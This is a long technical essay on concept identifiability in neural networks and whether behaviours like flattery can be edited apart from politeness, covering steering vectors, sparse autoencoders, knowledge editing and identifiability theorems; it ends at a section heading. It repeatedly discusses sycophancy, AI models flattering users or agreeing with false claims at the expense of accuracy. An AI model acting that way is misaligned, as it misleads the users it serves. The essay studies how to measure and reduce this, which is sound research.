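# Are the concepts inside a neural network identifiable enough to be edited independently?

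## What would it take to edit one concept and leave the others alone?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers often want to change one behavior of a trained model and keep the rest. For example, a common complaint is that models flatter users by calling their questions brilliant and their plans visionary. A developer might want to reduce the flattery without making the model less polite. Training a new model from scratch costs far too much for such a small change, so the developer edits the existing one.

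Editing flattery without changing politeness assumes that the network represents the two separately and that someone can find where it represents each. Both are concepts, which here means properties of text or behaviour that could in principle vary while others stay fixed. An edit is selective if it changes its target concept and leaves the other named concepts unchanged.

Flattery and politeness vary separately, at least in text. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its replies step by step to be more sycophantic, meaning keener to please the user at the expense of accuracy. Overt flattery rose sharply and then levelled off, while politeness was highest in the neutral replies. These results don't show whether a network keeps the two separate internally.

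### Activations and four kinds of edit

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then computes new vectors from the output of the layer below. These new vectors are called activations, and they change with the input. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. The weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine how each layer computes its activations, and they stay the same across inputs until someone changes them.

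The simplest edit adds a steering vector to the activations while the model runs. The editor collects examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, averages the activations over each set, and takes the difference as the vector v. At the chosen layer the activation h then becomes

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built separate vectors for exaggerated praise of the user, for agreement with a user's false claims and for agreement with true ones. In the open model Qwen3-30B, the vector for false agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the rate of the worst-affected other behaviour by 1.0. The praise vector in Llama 3.1 8B was stronger and less clean, at 38.8 points against 7.9. These are encouraging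 figures for the developer with the flattering model, though politeness was not among the three behaviours measured.

A second method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. The editor encodes an activation into feature values, changes one or more of them, decodes the result, and adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Bohacek and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which about 91 are active on an average input, and zeroed the features that rose steadily with sycophancy. In a test of only 50 scenarios, the edited model scored 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a steering vector, where lower is better. Editors can also turn features up. UNU's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* describes a "sycophantic praise" feature in that Anthropic model.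 When researchers held the feature at five times its normal level, the model's replies became exaggerated.

Knowledge-editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT make a small change to the weights of particular layers so that the model gives a new answer about a stored fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. The target is a single fact, so the edit should leave nearly every other fact in the model unchanged.

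Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but by further training on new examples. The editor specifies the target only through those examples, and the training procedure determines which weights change. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, had the model's side rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. Errors on factual and medical questions and on conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 when the user stated a false belief. When two of the models were instead fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style, their results ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. The increase in errors therefore comes from something about warmth, not from fine-tuning in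 itself.

### Concepts, mixtures and what evidence can fix

The theory behind these questions starts from a simple picture. A set of latent variables c = (c₁, …, cₙ), quantities that nobody observes, stands in for the concepts: c₁ might be flattery, c₂ politeness, c₃ the topic. An unknown mixing function g turns them into what people do observe,

x = g(c),

where x is a text or, in some studies, an activation. A learned representation h is a vector computed from x, and the hope is that its coordinates line up with the concepts. Nobody has to believe that texts literally come from a machine with a dial for flattery. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the latent variables as reference points for stating which distinctions the evidence could recover.

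The evidence usually fits several answers. For example, an autoencoder compresses x into coordinates and rebuilds x from them. If the coordinates are scrambled with any invertible function and the inverse is added to the front of the decoder, the new autoencoder rebuilds every x exactly as well as the old one. But a coordinate that used to track flattery might now track a blend of flattery and politeness. The set of answers that fit the available evidence equally well is an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions fix it up to a named equivalence class. Impossibility theorems show that without further assumptions the class is too large to be useful, so research has concentrated on shrinking it. Three sizes of equivalence class matter for editing.

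*Affine identification* recovers the concepts up to a linear mixing and a shift: h = Ac + b, where the invertible matrix A and the vector b are unknown. If c₁ is flattery, c₂ is politeness, h₁ = c₁ + c₂ and h₂ = c₁ − c₂, then lowering h₁ by one lowers flattery and politeness by a half each. Lowering both h₁ and h₂ by one would lower flattery by one and leave politeness unchanged. A direction that changes only flattery exists for every invertible A, but an editor who doesn't know A can't tell which direction it is. The editor can still conclude that a linear classifier can read the concepts off h as well as off c. Joshi and colleagues therefore list binary classification as the task for which this level of identification is enough.

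*Blockwise identification* recovers groups of concepts, called blocks, in which concepts can be mixed with others in their own block but not with those in other blocks. If flattery and politeness are in one block and topic and tense are in another, editing flattery may also change politeness but won't change topic or tense. Joshi and colleagues suggest this level of identification for steering. It is enough for editing flattery without changing politeness only if the two are in different blocks.

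*Elementwise identification* recovers each concept separately, up to reordering and separate rescaling, so changing one coordinate changes only one concept. The editor still has to learn which coordinate represents flattery and which direction increases it, but a handful of labelled examples is enough for that. Joshi and colleagues set this level as the minimum for knowledge editing, where the target is an individual item. A representation is called disentangled when each coordinate, or each block of coordinates, corresponds to one concept.

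Researchers can check which of these levels a representation has reached only when they know the true concepts, for example in generated sentences labeled for tense and sentiment. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well learned coordinates match known concepts one to one. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses four finer scores. Perfect informativeness and explicitness mean, roughly, that a simple linear readout recovers every concept, which corresponds to the affine level. Elementwise recovery also requires perfect disentanglement (each coordinate carries one concept) and perfect completeness (each concept sits in one coordinate).

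The ladder describes how h relates to the concepts in the input. In the theory's setting, a decoder turns an altered h back into an input x, so changing one well-identified coordinate of h produces an x that differs in one concept. A language model has no such decoder. Its later layers process the edited activation directly, and they may respond to it quite differently than they would to a text that really contained less flattery.

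### Reading a concept, changing it, and changing only it

Three claims need separate evidence: that someone can read a concept from the activations, that an edit changes that concept, and that the edit changes nothing else.

The usual evidence for the first claim is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Joshi and colleagues recount a case in which this evidence misled. A linear probe could read parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, with more than 97 percent accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so the model apparently made little use of it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports a related problem with SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning up a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias changed the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent. It also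 changed the age-bias score by 13 percent, although the feature does not particularly fire on text about age.

Evidence for the second claim comes from making the edit and measuring its effect on the target, which Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) call the self-effect in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. A large self-effect shows that the editor can change the behaviour, but not that they have found where the network represents it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors made for general critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, were not extracted from examples of sycophancy, yet they reduced it 68 percent as much as a purpose-built vector in one model and 98 percent as much in another.

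The third claim is that cross-effects, which are changes in one behaviour caused by an edit aimed at another, are common and can occur even when the self-effect is perfect. An evaluation of the target behaviour alone would miss them. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports steering experiments on models whose earlier fine-tuning had tied two behaviours together. In all three profiles tested, the steering vector for one behaviour raised it to 100 percent. The other behaviour, which never appeared without steering, then appeared in up to 60, 70 and 90 percent of cases across the three profiles.

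A claim that an edit changes "nothing else" should also come with a list of what was checked, because no experiment measures every concept. A finding of selectivity holds only for the behaviours the experimenters scored. Published work is often imprecise on such points. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported.

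Disjointness is a weaker property than selectivity. Two edits are disjoint if their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one edit, meant to reduce flattery, lowers flattery by two points and politeness by one, and another, meant to reduce formality, lowers formality by two and politeness by one. If the edits are disjoint, applying both lowers all three traits by two points, so the developer can predict the combined effect. But neither edit is selective, because each also lowers politeness.

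### Well-posed edits

Mathematicians call a problem well posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. An edit can meet a similar standard with a looser requirement for uniqueness.

First, a selective edit has to exist. If a network produced both flattery and politeness from one internal quantity, a general eagerness to please, and nothing later in the network distinguished the two, no change to that quantity would reduce flattery without also reducing politeness. This would be true however much the editor knew about the network.

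The second condition is determinacy, which means that the evidence has to determine what the edit does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, count a steering vector as identifiable only if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, produces the same outputs across all prompts and strengths. That is the right standard for claiming that a vector is the model's representation of formality. Editing requires less, since two vectors that do the same thing on every prompt work equally well. But an editor still has a problem if two candidate vectors match on the tested prompts and differ on others, or if they have the same effect on flattery but different effects on politeness, which nobody measured.

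The remaining condition is stability, meaning that small errors should change the effect only a little. Measurements by Vennemeyer and colleagues show that this can depend heavily on the choice of layer. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false agreement and true agreement were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical. Removing everything the first direction shares with the second leaves about 14 percent of its length, and scaling what is left back to full size multiplies any estimation error by about seven. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the same subtraction leaves the direction's length almost unchanged.

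### Where the question came from

The question is older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers on independent component analysis worked out when one can recover separate sources from mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. Disentanglement researchers later took up the problem for images, hoping that a network trained on pictures would devote one coordinate to an object's shape, another to its colour and another to its position. Work on causal representation learning then allowed the latent variables to influence one another, and researchers studied what extra data or assumptions would identify them. Interpretability researchers faced the same difficulty when they began to look for concepts in language models that were already trained.

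Mueller and colleagues point out that disentanglement and causal representation learning train a representation from scratch, so the researcher can choose data and a training objective that satisfy a theorem's assumptions. An editor starts with a network that somebody else trained for another purpose, and its activations may satisfy none of those assumptions, so the theorems may not carry over. The editor can, however, open the network, run the same prompt many times, and overwrite any activation. Causal representation learning also relies heavily on experiments on the latent variables themselves, which the editor cannot do. The editor sets activations or weights and has to judge from the resulting text which concepts changed.

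## Why can data alone not settle which concepts are the true ones?

Suppose that flattery and politeness are independent of each other, and that across a large collection of texts each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Write z₁ for flattery and z₂ for politeness, and define two new quantities:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

A text with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0 has u = 1.41 and v = 1.41. The new pair carries the same information as the old one, because z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2. The probability density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on the sum of their squares, and u² + v² always equals z₁² + z₂², so u and v are also independent standard normal variables. As with the scrambled autoencoder, a mixing function that first converts u and v back to z₁ and z₂ produces exactly the same texts, so more texts would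 give no reason to choose one pair over the other.

The choice matters when someone makes an edit. Raising u by 1 with v held fixed raises z₁ and z₂ by 0.71 each. An editor who had found u and raised it would make text both more flattering and more polite, and could not tell from the texts that a more selective edit was possible.

Turning the axes by any other angle works just as well, so there are infinitely many such pairs. Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which explains a set of measurements by hidden factors, and called it factor rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it partly by counting. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Ten variables have only 55 variances and covariances, but the matrix that mixes ten factors has 100 entries,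 so there are too few equations to solve for it.

### Linear mixing and the shape of the distribution

The bell curve is a special case. Suppose instead that z₁ and z₂ are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the texts fill a square when plotted. Then u reaches its maximum of 1.41 only when both concepts equal 1, where v must be 0. When u is 0, v can lie anywhere between −1.41 and 1.41. The range of v therefore depends on u, so the two are no longer independent. Someone looking for an independent pair would reject u and v and keep turning the axes until they lined up with the sides of the square.

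Linear independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that x = As, where x is the list of measurements, s is a list of independent sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. If at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to their order, sign and scale, which is elementwise identification. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this intuitively using the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables usually looks more like a bell curve than the variables themselves do, so an algorithm can search for the combinations of measurements that look least like a bell curve, and each of those will be a single source.

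Their proof uses the curvature of each source's log density. For a Gaussian source, the curvature is the same everywhere, so every rotation leaves the sources independent. For any other source, it varies from point to point, and the recovered sources can be independent only if they are the original ones, possibly reordered or with their signs flipped. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) traces the result to theorems about the normal distribution from the 1930s to the 1950s, which ICA researchers later rediscovered.

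### Nonlinear mixing

Concepts almost certainly combine into text nonlinearly, and once nonlinear mixing is allowed, the ambiguity returns for every distribution. The statistician Georges Darmois had found the reason by 1952.

Suppose we measure the length and warmth of a chatbot's replies and find that longer replies tend to be warmer. We can rank each reply by warmth among replies of the same length and record its percentile. At every length, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so percentile is independent of length. Length and percentile together determine warmth, so no information is lost. But we could equally well start with warmth and rank replies by length among equally warm ones, or start with a blend of the two measurements. Each starting point gives a different pair of independent quantities that explains the data perfectly. We can also easily reshape a quantity to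 follow any distribution, so knowing that the true concepts are non-Gaussian no longer helps.

Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function, and showed how to construct families of them. The problem is slightly worse in practice, because flattery and politeness probably aren't independent in real text. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, point out that Darmois's method produces independent components even when the true sources depend on each other. In that case, an algorithm that searches for independent coordinates will find some, but they cannot be the true concepts.

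### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile built many systems to find disentangled representations from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem about this problem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps f from the range of z to itself such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j).

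The proof builds such a map in four steps. Here they are for a text at the 90th percentile for flattery and the 50th for politeness:

1. Replace each concept by its percentile, which gives (0.90, 0.50). Whatever the original distributions were, percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile on the bell curve, which gives (1.28, 0). The two variables are now independent and standard normal.
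3. Rotate them by taking the sum and the difference, each divided by √2. This gives (0.91, 0.91) and leaves the distribution unchanged, as in the example with u and v.
4. Undo the second step, which gives the percentiles (0.82, 0.82), and then the first, which returns each coordinate to its original scale.

In symbols, f = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ A ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F, where F turns concepts into percentiles, Φ does the same for standard normal variables, and A is the rotation. The construction also works for the concepts that filled a square. A rotation alone would be detectable because it would tilt the square, but the last step bends the rotated points back into the original square.

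The new coordinates look exactly like concepts but work badly as controls. Suppose an editor lowers the first one from 0.82 to 0.50 and holds the second at 0.82. Reversing the steps shows that flattery falls from the 90th percentile to the 74th, and politeness from the 50th to the 26th. The edit was supposed to change one thing, but it changed both, and it changed politeness more than flattery.

A representation that is disentangled with respect to z must be entangled with respect to f(z), and the observations have the same distribution either way. Even infinitely many observations therefore cannot settle which coordinates are the true ones, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's result. Locatello's team also described it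 as consistent with earlier results, and saw its novelty in explicitly constructing completely mixed coordinates.

### Twelve thousand models

The theorem leaves open whether a training method might still find the right factors in practice, for reasons outside the proof. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. All were variational autoencoders, which are autoencoders with random noise in their coordinates, here ten per image. The team compared six methods, each with a different extra term in the training objective to encourage disentanglement. They ran each method at six strengths and with 50 random seeds, which set random choices such as the initial weights.

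The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength setting together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Training fifty models and keeping the best would get around this, but the team found no reliable way to recognise the best one without labels. Quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The team also tried choosing a method and strength on one data set, where labels were available, and reusing them on another. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3 percent of trials, compared with about 50 percent by chance. When the disentanglement score also changed, the figure fell to 54.9 percent. Reusing the setting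 on the same data set with the same score and a new seed gave 80.7 percent, so good settings exist, but finding them took labels for that data set. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, covers more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reaches the same conclusions.

These were small models on simple pictures, and scores have since improved. On a standard set of images of coloured 3D shapes, the method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) scored 0.84 for disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for one of the older methods. But its scores varied no less between seeds, with a spread of about 0.11, compared with about 0.08 for the older method. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*,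 Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with no special objective and then applied linear ICA to its coordinates. This raised the score for how far each coordinate carries a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, averaged over four data sets, which was higher than the specialised methods they compared. But they still used labels to select the models.

### What the theorem does not rule out

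The theorem shows that, for arbitrary generative models, any set of concepts and any mixing function have a rival explanation, though the rival's mixing function may be very strange. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that favours the right factors. A method then needs a bias towards certain solutions, and those solutions have to be correct for the kind of data it is given.

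One proposal is to restrict the mixing function. In ICA's example of voices and microphones, each speaker affects the recordings through their position in the room, and the positions are not chosen to suit one another. Gresele and colleagues turn this into the condition that, at every point, small changes in different sources move the observation in perpendicular directions. Rival solutions of the kind Darmois constructed typically violate this condition.

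Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) take the idea further in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* by dropping the independence requirement. Their examples of distinct but correlated concepts are hair length and gender, and altitude and temperature. They require the perpendicular effects and some technical conditions, and every combination of values must be possible, such as high altitude and warmth in a heated room on a mountain. They prove that the observations then determine the concepts up to order and a separate rescaling of each. They also trained 720 models on generated data that met these conditions. Models with and without the perpendicularity constraint fitted the data equally well, but only those with it recovered the true factors, often almost perfectly.

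Simon and colleagues present this result as a challenge to the impossibility claims, but the two are compatible because the impossibility claims allow any mixing function and this result allows only some. The example with u and v shows why the proofs need further conditions. If changes in z₁ and z₂ move the text in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts, so do changes in u and v, so perpendicularity alone can't separate the pairs. The proofs exclude this case by allowing at most one Gaussian concept or by requiring the concepts to have a bounded range. Text also seems unlikely to meet the main condition, since the same words can change two concepts at once, as when opening a reply with "What a thoughtful question" makes it both more flattering and more polite.

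There is some evidence from real data that structure can pick out useful axes. Nelson and colleagues took a large model trained on microscope images of cells and tried to detect from its representation whether someone had disabled a particular gene. After standardising the coordinates, they rotated them either with ICA or at random. Both versions contain the same information, and by the argument from the bell curve they would work equally well if the data were Gaussian. For all six genes, the ICA version gave slightly better detection on new batches of images, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the data were non-Gaussian in at least one direction, but not that each ICA axis matches something a biologist would name.

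### An editor who has the weights

The learner in the theorem sees only observations. An editor's access to the trained network removes part of the problem.

To begin with, the luck of the seed no longer matters in the same way. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where repeated training runs arrive at the same representation, from structural identifiability, where the representation matches the true factors. An editor who wants to change one existing model can do without the first. The seed has already had its effect, and the activations are there to measure. (The difficulty comes back if the editor trains a sparse autoencoder on them, since its features can differ between runs.)

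An editor can also detect a bad control by intervening. Suppose the editor has found u and v, raises u by 1, and has people rate the output. Flattery and politeness each go up by 0.71. Raising v by 1 instead raises flattery by 0.71 and lowers politeness by 0.71. From these four numbers, the editor can work out that raising both u and v by 0.71 raises flattery by 1 and leaves politeness unchanged. The two experiments remove an ambiguity that no amount of unlabelled text could, because the raters supplied separate measurements of flattery and politeness, which the text lacked.

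With nonlinear mixing, two experiments are not enough, because the right combination depends on the text. Suppose the coordinates come from the four-step construction, measured in percentiles, and the editor wants to lower flattery from the 90th percentile to the 50th. For a text of median politeness, both coordinates have to fall by 0.32. For a text at the 90th percentile of politeness, the first has to fall by 0.15 and the second by 0.32. A steering vector pushes every text in the same direction, so no single vector, at any strength, can make both edits without also changing politeness.

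Other ambiguities remain even with full access to the network. The weights don't determine how flattery turns into text, which was the unknown function in the theorem. Even the question of what a network computes can have several answers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applied strict causal tests to simple trained networks. It found many circuits (parts of the network) that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several interpretations of each circuit that passed the tests. Explanations that pass the same tests can still imply different edits.

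The hardest ambiguity to resolve is in the concepts themselves. Simon and colleagues note that unsupervised disentanglement presupposes a definition of concepts that doesn't depend on people. Their example is a ball on a field. One can describe its position by two distances, along the field and across it, or by its distance and angle from a fixed point. On a rectangular field their criterion favours the first description, because every combination of the two distances can occur. On a curved stretch of running track the same criterion would favour distance and angle, regardless of which description people use.

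Flattery depends on human usage in the same way. One rater may count a sincere compliment as politeness and another as flattery. Both raters use the two concepts consistently, but an edit that is selective by the first rater's scores may not be by the second's. Inspecting the weights might show that the network processes sincere and insincere compliments differently, but the editor would still have to decide which to reduce.

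## What extra evidence makes concepts identifiable?

In the example with u and v, the editor relied on raters who could already score flattery and politeness separately. Researchers have studied how well concepts can be identified from weaker evidence, such as a label for each text's source or pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts. Their theorems rule out alternative sets of concepts under certain assumptions, and an editor needs to know whether those assumptions could hold for a language model.

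### Texts from several settings

Suppose half the texts are letters and half are reviews. Among the letters, flattery and politeness are independent and both have a variance of 1, as before. Among the reviews they are also independent, but flattery has a variance of 4. The rotated pair u and v fits the letters perfectly. But among the reviews, u and v have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they tend to rise and fall together. Requiring concepts to be independent within each genre therefore rules out u and v.

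*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general theorem and a method, the identifiable variational autoencoder. The mixing function can be any one-to-one function, even a nonlinear one, as long as it is the same in every setting. Within a setting, the n concepts must be independent, and each must follow a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. If each distribution has k adjustable parameters, the learner needs nk + 1 settings whose parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. For example, ten normally distributed concepts whose means and variances both change (k = 2) would require 21 settings.

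The proof compares how likely the same text x is in two settings, s₀ and s₁. The density of x depends on the density of its concepts and on how much the mixing function stretches the space around them. Nobody knows the stretching, but it is the same in both settings and cancels when we divide one density by the other. What remains is

log p(x | s₁) − log p(x | s₀) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(cᵢ) [λᵢⱼ(s₁) − λᵢⱼ(s₀)] + constant,

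where the λs are the parameters in each setting and each T is a fixed function of a single concept, such as cᵢ or cᵢ² for a normal distribution. Enough data would reveal the left-hand side, so any rival set of concepts has to give the same value for every text. With nk comparisons of this kind, the rival's version of the Ts can differ from the true one only by a linear remix and a shift. Further theorems remove the remix in most cases, including when k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough. The result is elementwise identification, with a rescaling of each concept that may be nonlinear.

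Normal distributions are an exception when only their means shift. If the reviews had a mean flattery of 2 and a variance still equal to 1, u and v would each have a mean of 1.41 among the reviews and would still be independent. Extra genres that change only the average flattery would therefore not reveal the rotation.

In simulations with five sources and 40 settings, the method reached an MCC above 0.95, while three kinds of autoencoder that ignored the settings failed to recover the sources. The theory also assumes conditions that no real training run meets. *I Don't Need u*, a 2021 paper on nonlinear ICA, lists infinite data, an infinitely flexible model and an optimiser that finds the globally best solution.

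For a language model, the setting could be a text's genre, website or language, or the instructions in the prompt. Finding enough settings would be easy, but finding ones in which the concepts are independent is harder, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) criticises the method for ruling out dependence within a setting. Among reviews, for example, the warm ones are probably both more flattering and more polite than the cold ones. Text also causes a technical problem because it is discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues originally extended their theorem to discrete observations but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof, although their experiments suggest that identification is possible with discrete data too. The theorem could still apply to activations, which are continuous.

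### One perfect intervention per concept

Other researchers drop the assumption that concepts are independent and let them cause one another, but their methods require experiments, called interventions. Squires, Seigal and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022). A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its direct causes. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but can leave the variable random, and a do-intervention sets the variable to a fixed value.

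Squires and colleagues assume that the latent variables influence one another linearly and are mixed linearly to produce the observed data. They prove that ordinary data, plus data from one perfect intervention on each latent variable, determine the variables and the causal links between them, up to relabelling and scale. The learner doesn't have to know which variable each intervention targeted.

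The proof uses inverse covariance matrices. An intervention changes only how one variable depends on its causes, so it changes the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank 1 if the variable has no causes and of rank 2 otherwise (rank counts the independent directions in which a matrix acts). The algorithm first finds the variables without causes, then the variables whose causes it has already found, and so on until it has the whole causal order. The perfect interventions then separate each variable from its causes. Once a variable no longer depends on anything else, its equation contains that variable alone, which identifies the combination of measurements it corresponds to.

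In the worst case, one intervention per variable is also necessary. Squires and colleagues give an example in which one hidden variable lowers another and the experimenter intervenes only on the cause, reducing its variance to a quarter of its original value. A second model, in which the two variables are independent and mix differently into the measurements, matches the first model's covariances both with and without the intervention. An editor using this evidence could not tell whether either variable affects the other.

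The method can also need a lot of data. Squires and colleagues used 2,500 to 250,000 samples per setting with five latent variables and strong effects, and one million to 100 million for weaker effects modelled on data from cancer cells. Nonlinear mixing also needs more experiments. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, prove that two different perfect interventions per variable, together with ordinary data, are enough for any smooth, invertible mixing.

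### Soft interventions and a wrong variable

Perfect interventions are hard to arrange, so it matters how much soft ones can do. Let c₁ be formality and c₂ politeness, and suppose that formality makes a text more polite:

c₂ = a·c₁ + n,

where n is noise that doesn't depend on formality. Now consider a rival to politeness, r = c₂ + 0.5c₁. No information is lost, because c₂ = r − 0.5c₁. The rival also obeys an equation of the same form, r = (a + 0.5)c₁ + n.

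A soft intervention on politeness might change the coefficient from a to b and the noise from n to m, so that c₂ = b·c₁ + m. The rival then follows r = (b + 0.5)c₁ + m, which is what a soft intervention on r would produce. Intervening on formality doesn't help distinguish c₂ from r, because it changes c₁ and leaves both equations unchanged. The two explain the results equally well, however many of these experiments we run.

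A perfect intervention makes c₂ = m, which doesn't depend on formality. The rival becomes r = 0.5c₁ + m, which still does. More generally, after the intervention, the covariance of c₂ + k·c₁ with formality is k·Var(c₁), which is zero only when k = 0. But the learner has to know that the intervention was perfect, because the same data would also fit a soft intervention on r that lowered its coefficient on c₁ from a + 0.5 to 0.5.

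In this example, mistaking r for politeness causes errors in edits to the cause, formality, but not in edits to the effect, politeness. Suppose a law firm wants a model to write more formally and stay just as polite. An editor who has mistaken r for politeness raises c₁ by 1 and holds r fixed. Since c₂ = r − 0.5c₁, politeness falls by 0.5. For example, a text with formality 1 and politeness 1 has r = 1.5, and the edit gives it formality 2 and politeness 0.5. If the editor instead raises r by 1 and holds formality fixed, politeness rises by exactly 1, as intended.

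Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023) note this ambiguity as a limit on their own theorem in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*. For polynomial mixing, and under certain conditions on the causal effects, they can recover the causal graph and predict the effect of new combinations of interventions, but they can never rule out a model in which a cause has been added to its effect. Without those conditions, soft interventions can leave even the direction of causation undetermined. In one of their examples, the first variable causes the second and each intervention shifts one of them by a constant, yet a model with the causation reversed also fits all the data.

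In larger graphs, the ambiguity affects only some variables. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) shows that a variable stays mixed with one of its direct causes if that cause also directly affects everything the variable directly affects. In the example, politeness affects no other variable, so it stays mixed with formality. Suppose we add hedging, which politeness increases and formality affects only through politeness. If we describe the system with r, hedging appears to depend on both r and formality, and the coefficient on formality is −0.5 times the coefficient on r in every setting. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that the coefficients vary freely between settings, which rules out this fixed ratio, so politeness no longer mixes with formality.

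They also prove that where the condition holds, the mixing is unavoidable with soft interventions, even ones arbitrarily close to perfect. For example, if an intervention leaves politeness with a coefficient of 0.01, it leaves r with 0.51, and we can't tell from the data which of the two should be near zero.

### Prompts and activation edits as interventions

Asking a model for a formal reply changes the concepts in the text it writes. How formality shows up in words presumably stays the same, so the replies can serve as data from a new setting. But the instruction is probably a soft intervention, because replies to legal questions will still be more formal than replies to jokes. It may also change politeness directly, in which case it intervenes on two concepts at once.

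An experimenter could approximate a perfect intervention by choosing a level of formality at random for each question and asking the model to write at that level. The model would have to comply so well that the formality of the reply no longer depended on the question. Raters could check this, but their ratings would be the kind of measurement that the theorems are meant to make unnecessary.

Prompts that change several concepts at once can still help identify them. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that experimenters can hardly target a single latent variable before they know what the latent variables are. For linear systems with mostly non-Gaussian noise, they prove that n sufficiently different settings are enough to identify n variables, even if every setting changes many of them. The variables remain mixed with some of their causes, as described above. If each soft intervention targets one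 variable, the number of interventions needed can grow with the square of n. If the concepts were close enough to linear, varied prompts might therefore be better evidence than attempts to change one concept at a time.

Activation edits look more like interventions, because the editor controls them exactly. Adding a steering vector is a soft intervention on the activation, because it shifts the activation by the same amount for every prompt and the result still depends on the prompt. If the editor instead holds a sparse autoencoder feature at a set value, the feature no longer depends on the prompt, which makes the edit a do-intervention on that feature.

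But these interventions change numbers inside the network, while the theorems require interventions on concepts. Let x be the activation that a text produces. The edited activation x + αv corresponds to an intervention on flattery only if it could have come from a text with a different level of flattery, and with its other concepts at the values they would have after that intervention. An editor can't check this without already knowing how the network represents flattery. Exact control over a feature is not enough, since changing Claude 3 Sonnet's gender-bias feature also affected age bias.

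An experimenter could instead treat the texts written by a steered model as data from a new setting. The theorems would then apply only if steering left the relation between concepts and words unchanged. Strong steering that made the text repetitive or garbled would violate this condition.

### Pairs that differ in a few concepts

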